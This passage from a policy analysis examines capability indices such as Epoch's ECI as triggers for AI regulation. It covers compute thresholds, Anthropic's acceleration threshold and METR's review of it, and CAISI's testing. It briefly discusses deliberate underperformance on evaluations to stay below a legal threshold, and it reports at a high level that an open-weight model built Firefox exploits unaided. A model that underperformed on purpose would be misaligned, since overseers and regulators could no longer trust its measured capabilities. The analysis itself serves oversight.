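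The method also raised false alarms in simulations of steady progress, reporting an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average, and between 14 and 54 percent depending on the noise and the length of the record. If the pace of progress doubled in 10 out of 100 periods and the method caught every case, it would also raise about 34 false alarms in the other 90, so fewer than a quarter of its alarms would be real.

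An alarm of this kind is a reason to look for other evidence, as Ho and colleagues recommend, but it is too weak to justify burdensome measures by itself. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real changes. The 2024 acceleration, the best-supported one in the record, was 1.95-fold, just short of the twofold threshold the researchers applied to it.

The simulation also leaves out some practical delays. Epoch can score a model only after someone has tested it on enough benchmarks, so an acceleration inside a company would not appear in the index until the company released the resulting models or reported on them.

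### How much compute a given capability takes

A model can be more capable than its predecessors because its developer used more compute or because the developer used it better. Ho and colleagues separate the two with an equation:

C = k ln F + b

C is capability in raw units, F is training compute in FLOP, and ln is the natural logarithm. k is how much capability rises with compute. b is the quality of the methods, so a model with a higher b is more capable for the same compute.

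Compute has grown as methods have improved, so their effects are hard to separate by looking at frontier models. The researchers therefore estimated k from families of models that one developer had trained in different sizes with the same methods and data, since differences in capability within such a family should come from compute. They had enough data for three families of four models each, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, all from Meta. The four original Llama models were released on the same day in February 2023, and their ECI scores range from 96 for the smallest to 110 for the largest.

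The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 raw units (0.168 × ln 10), or roughly nine ECI points.

Once k is known, b can be calculated for every other model with known compute, since b = C − k ln F. Ho and colleagues left out distilled models, whose training compute doesn't include the teacher's. Among the remaining frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so k ln F must fall by the same amount each year to keep C constant. With k = 0.168, ln F falls by 0.297 / 0.168, or about 1.77. The compute F needed to reach the same C therefore falls by a factor of e^1.77, or about six, each year.

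At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁴ in a year and 2.8 × 10²³ in two. After about fifteen months, a capability that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in the American state laws, would take only 10²⁵, the European threshold.

Better methods would still raise capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stopped growing. That is a little over half the total trend of 0.55 units a year.

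The sixfold figure is very uncertain, mostly because estimates of k differ across the three families. If compute contributes less to capability, then under the equation more of the observed progress comes from methods.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed in two years for what takes 10²⁵ FLOP today |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2–10×) | 4.0 × 10²³ |
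| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1–10×) | 6.3 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7–50×) | 2.5 × 10²² |

*Estimates from Ho and colleagues, with 95 percent intervals in brackets. The last column applies each central estimate for two years.*

The full range runs from 1 (no fall) to 50 times a year. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to drop it. When they instead followed the models with the best methods at each date (the highest b), rather than the most capable models, their central estimate was about nine times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

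The equation assumes that k is the same at every scale and constant over time. If new methods help large training runs more than small ones, the compute needed could fall faster at 10²⁵ FLOP than at 10²¹. The researchers had too little data to check this, and all three families predate reasoning models. Better data would have to come from the leading companies, but Epoch AI has much less information on compute for closed models, especially recent ones.

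The available evidence suggests that training compute alone can be a poor guide to how those models rank. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* lists an analysis which found that OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. GPT-5 came out less than six months after GPT-4.5 and scores about 12 points higher on the index. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

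This supports reviewing compute thresholds often, because even the two lower central estimates imply a fall of at least fourfold a year. But the estimates vary too widely for a regulator to know how far to move a threshold. Over two years, the difference between a fourfold and a twentyfold yearly fall is a factor of 25.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Falling compute requirements also make it easier for developers with fewer chips to catch up. Many of these developers release open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are public. The lag between closed and open-weight models is therefore roughly how long a regulator has before a new capability becomes available to anyone.

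Epoch's most recent estimate of this lag is for cybersecurity. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160 on the Cyber ECI. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 157 in March and its GPT-5.5 162 in April, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind. The lag on the general index was similar a year earlier. Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in November 2025, scores 146.1, between Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from March of that year (144.6) and OpenAI's o3 from April (147.1).

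A lag measured this way is the number of months since closed models reached the same score. Open-weight developers may need more or less time than that to reach today's frontier. In October the best closed models had a Cyber ECI of 171, so GLM-5.3 was 11 points behind. Some of the cyber scores are based on only a few tests, and benchmark tuning may make the gap look smaller than it is.

Even a model half a year behind can do damage. In an offline test at Epoch, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each. It worked backward from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but had not yet delivered to users. The attacks could read files on a visitor's computer and send them to the attacker. Epoch's researchers could not get the same result against Chrome.

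## Capability scores as triggers for legal and safety duties

A capability trigger imposes duties when a model's measured abilities reach some level. With an index like the ECI, lawmakers could write the trigger as a fixed score, a position relative to the best models, or a rate of growth. No known law or bill uses the ECI in any of these ways, but one company's policy and a US government testing program come close.

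### Three ways to set the trigger

Suppose a law covered every model that scores at least 160. It could include or exclude Claude Fable 5, depending on whether it used Epoch's best estimate or one end of the 90 percent interval. The table applies each version of the rule to Epoch's September scores.

| Model | ECI (90% interval) | Best estimate counts | Lower end must reach 160 | Upper end is enough |
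| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 (159.3–165.8) | covered | not covered | covered |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 (156.1–161.2) | not covered | not covered | covered |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | not covered | not covered | not covered |

If the uncertainty is roughly bell-shaped, there is about a 90 percent chance that Fable 5's true score exceeds 160. The lower-end rule effectively requires a 95 percent chance. It also rewards developers for having few test results, because sparse data widen the interval. Under the upper-end rule, a developer near the threshold benefits from more testing, which is probably the incentive a regulator wants.

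A fixed score has one clear advantage over a fixed amount of compute. A threshold of 160 covers any model that scores that high, however little compute its developer used to train it. But the best models gain about 14 points a year, so a threshold set at the frontier would soon cover ordinary models. That would be wasteful unless a score of 160 indicates a dangerous ability, and not just where the frontier was when the law was written. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, describes a discouraging precedent. American export controls in the 1990s defined supercomputers by their theoretical operations per second. The government had to revise the figure repeatedly as ordinary computers improved, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete, which left the controls ineffective for several years.

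In May 2024, California's Senate passed an early version of SB 1047 that contained something like a fixed capability threshold. The bill covered models trained on more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and also models whose compute should let them match the benchmark performance of a 10²⁶ model "in 2024". No such model existed for comparison, because the most capable models then had used about half that compute or less. The Assembly later replaced the benchmark clause with a $100 million cost floor, and Governor Newsom vetoed the bill. The benchmark clause would have extended the bill to capable models that needed little compute, while the cost floor could only exclude models.

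Other definitions compare a model with the most capable ones. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper on outside audits of AI companies, counts AI as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art on broad benchmarks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, launched in 2023 with a stricter definition that included only large models more capable than the most advanced existing ones. Gemini 3 Pro held the ECI record in early December 2025 with a score of about 153, so a year later the one-year rule would cover models that score about 153 or more. The Forum's definition would cover only a model that beat Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174.

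A threshold set relative to the frontier moves without amendment, but the one-year rule stops covering a dangerous model a year after the frontier passes it. In *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Michelle Lopes Maldonado proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, to write a capability-based definition in consultation with industry and update it regularly. Her definition would use capabilities relevant to the harms these laws address, so a general score like the ECI would not be enough on its own.

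The EU could probably move toward using capability scores as triggers without a new law. Its AI Act already provides for judging high-impact capabilities with "indicators and benchmarks", and the European Commission can supplement them as technology changes.

A rate of capability growth is harder to use as a trigger for legal duties because a single model has no rate, so the trigger would have to apply to a developer or the whole industry. Its main use would be to detect AI systems speeding up the development of their successors, and Anthropic has adopted a trigger for that purpose.

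### Anthropic's acceleration threshold

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework last revised in July, has a threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The acceleration counts only if Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect and twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three model generations before AI contributed significantly. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling.

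Doubling the pace of progress means making two years of progress in one. If a normal year's progress were equivalent to using nine times as much compute, a year at double the pace would be equivalent to using 81 times as much. In the equation Ho and colleagues use, capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so doubling the pace means gaining twice as many index points a year.

Crossing the threshold would require Anthropic to obtain an outside review of any risk report it redacted significantly. If Anthropic also had a clear lead over its competitors, it would delay development as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

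To measure the pace, Anthropic built its own version of Epoch's index, the Anthropic ECI (AECI). It introduced the AECI in April in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. The AECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Few benchmarks and models link the internal and public results, so AECI scores are not comparable with Epoch's.

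Anthropic then calculated a slope ratio, the recent pace of progress divided by the earlier pace, for its own record-setting models. It tried three break points and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. The score for Mythos Preview was uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure it well. Anthropic thought the choice of benchmarks was the largest source of uncertainty.

Most of that range is above two, yet Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the threshold. The company treats the slope ratio as a way to rule out acceleration. If progress hasn't sped up, AI can't be speeding it up, but if it has, someone must still find the cause. Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking AI was not the cause of a doubling:

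- Interviews with the staff responsible traced the identifiable gains to human research done without significant AI help.
- The slope reflects work done with earlier models, and so can't show what Mythos Preview will contribute.
- Staff estimated that the model made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress.
- Early reports of major research contributions by the model shrank when the company checked them.

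Anthropic relied most on a broader judgment that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. The company held the conclusion with less confidence than it had for any earlier model. The interviews are the most direct evidence about the cause, but Anthropic acknowledged that they are the hardest to substantiate in public.

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below 2 and a statement that exceeding 2 was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but said the models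 of mid-July might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described the model's effect on AI research as "in line with current trends". METR's (2026) findings were consistent with that assessment, but it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and ran only a few tests itself.

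METR then got much more access, and from August to October its staff interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the figure to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models.

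METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the explanation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it redacted the information because it could help other developers move faster.

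Whether 1.9 counts as double is disputed. Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Anthropic told prospective investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Days later it released Claude Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic making that decision so soon after METR's report, and called the company's judgments about such thresholds "a function of vibes".

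METR (2026) also evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release and thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. That doesn't settle the dispute, because a model can meet the policy's acceleration test without fully automating research. METR also recorded those observations in September, before it finished the larger assessment.

Estimates differ on how much productivity must rise to double the pace of AI progress. In April, Anthropic estimated that it would take roughly a fortyfold gain, about ten times the fourfold gain its staff reported. Cotra puts the figure at about tenfold. She assumes that better methods must arrive two to three times as fast, and that research labor and computing power for experiments matter about equally. Labor must then speed up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times, which she raises to about ten because new ideas get harder to find.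 Anthropic staff now informally report a twelvefold gain, which would be enough on Cotra's estimate but far too little on Anthropic's April estimate.

A regulator could not adopt this rule as it stands, because Anthropic chooses the benchmarks, holds the evidence on causes and decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. The method is also too imprecise to support an exact cutoff at two, given METR's wide interval and the 38 percent false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues found in simulations of a similar test.

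### CAISI's government scale

The closest government precedent is CAISI's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model. It avoids one of these problems because CAISI does not develop the models it tests. CAISI placed the model on a scale derived from item response theory (IRT) and, as in standard IRT, scored each task separately. Its formula has no slopes, so the probability of success depends only on the gap between the model's capability and the task's difficulty.

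Each additional 200 points on CAISI's scale triples a model's odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a 460-point gap that multiplies the odds by about 12.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind the American frontier, at roughly the level of GPT-5. In DeepSeek's own results, V4 was level with models only about two months old. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. On the public GPQA Diamond questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting programs in another language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

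CAISI committed to its set of benchmarks in advance and reproduced DeepSeek's result on GPQA Diamond to check for errors in its set-up. Keeping tests private makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents DeepSeek and everyone else from verifying the scores. CAISI's evaluation currently informs policy without triggering any duty, but verification would matter more if scores triggered legal duties. For example, a law covering models within six months of the frontier would apply to DeepSeek V4 based on DeepSeek's figures but not on CAISI's. A regulator that used hidden tests to impose duties would need to let developers contest the results, perhaps by having an independent laboratory rerun the tests.

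### Objections to a capability trigger

Some objections concern timing. According to the Institute for Law & AI's paper, capability definitions are poorly suited to regulating development because a score comes only after training, though they can be used before release. Developers can test snapshots during training, but precautions against theft have to start earlier. Release may also be too late to require a score. For example, Anthropic put an early version of Mythos Preview into internal use on 24 February, six weeks before it published the system card. A rule could instead require a score before the first widespread internal use.

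Developers could also game the tests. They already have reasons to tune models to benchmarks, and a legal trigger would give some of them a reason to score low. Low scores make a model harder to sell, and they are hard to fake for a public model, because anyone can test it and Epoch uses the best result on each benchmark. Private tests like CAISI's are a reasonable defense against tuning but a weaker one against deliberate underperformance, particularly when a model is just above the threshold and its developer needs to lower the score by only a point or two.

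Epoch can't score models that it and other testers can't use, and those may matter most. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that Anthropic's public models alone are consistent with a single jump at Mythos Preview and no other change in pace. Including recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9 times, and Mowshowitz thinks it made that explanation untenable. The AECI shows that a developer can score its unreleased models, and both Epoch and METR tested Mythos Preview before its release. But they had Anthropic's permission, and a law would have to make such access compulsory.

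Revisions to published scores, like the one that raised GPT-6 Astra's, are easier to handle. A law could name a dated edition of the index and freeze the difficulty and slope of each benchmark, as Epoch already does when it calculates a domain ECI. A model's score would then change only if its own benchmark results changed. The regulator would have to issue a new edition every year or two, before the strongest models saturated the old benchmarks.

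A harder objection to answer is that general ability differs from dangerous ability. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek V4 trailed Claude Opus 4.6 by about 200 points overall but scored slightly higher (74 percent against 72) on FrontierScience, a test of physics, chemistry and biology. A regulator relying on a general score could therefore clear a model that is unusually strong in a field the regulator worries about.

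A Cyber ECI would measure the danger more directly, at least for hacking. But some of its benchmarks are internal company tests, and even specialized benchmarks saturate. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic gave it from Cybench, a public hacking benchmark. By testing the model on real software, Anthropic learned that it could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and restricted it for that reason. A Cyber ECI could help a regulator choose which models need such testing, but could not replace it.

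A U.S. agency that inferred a power to define "frontier model" from an ambiguous statute could lose in court, because the Supreme Court's 2024 *Loper Bright* decision means courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable reading of such a statute. The Institute for Law & AI's paper argues that Congress can largely avoid this risk by explicitly authorizing the agency to define the term. Congress must also give the agency some guiding principle, though the Supreme Court has struck down laws for lacking one only twice, both in 1935.

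Tying legal duties to a private index would be riskier, because Epoch can change its method at any time. Congress could instead state the principle, such as covering models within a year of the frontier, and authorize CAISI to choose the tests, with the ECI as one piece of evidence. Slow rulemaking would still be a problem. It ordinarily takes several months to several years, and at the current pace the frontier would rise 28 points in two years. Congress could shorten the procedure by statute.

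### Compute first, capability tests second

Most of these objections apply to using a score alone. Heim and Koessler favor a two-stage rule that uses compute as the first filter and capability tests to determine further duties, which avoids many of the objections. Regulators can require notification, protection against theft and testing before wide internal use without first having a score.

The general score would then help sort the models. Suppose a developer trains a model on more than 10²⁵ FLOP in December 2026 and it scores 140, below what OpenAI's o1 reached two years earlier. The developer could probably stop at notification and basic tests. A model whose interval reached the current one-year line of about 153 would go on to tests for specific dangerous abilities, such as hacking or help with biological weapons. Those results, not the ECI, would determine burdensome duties such as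 restrictions on release. In the EU, a developer could also offer a model's ECI score as evidence to rebut the AI Act's presumption.

The rule would also need to cover capable models trained on little compute. The regulator could assess any model whose public results put it near the frontier, whatever its training compute. This would catch distilled models that the first filter missed, but usually only after release, which is too late for open-weight models.
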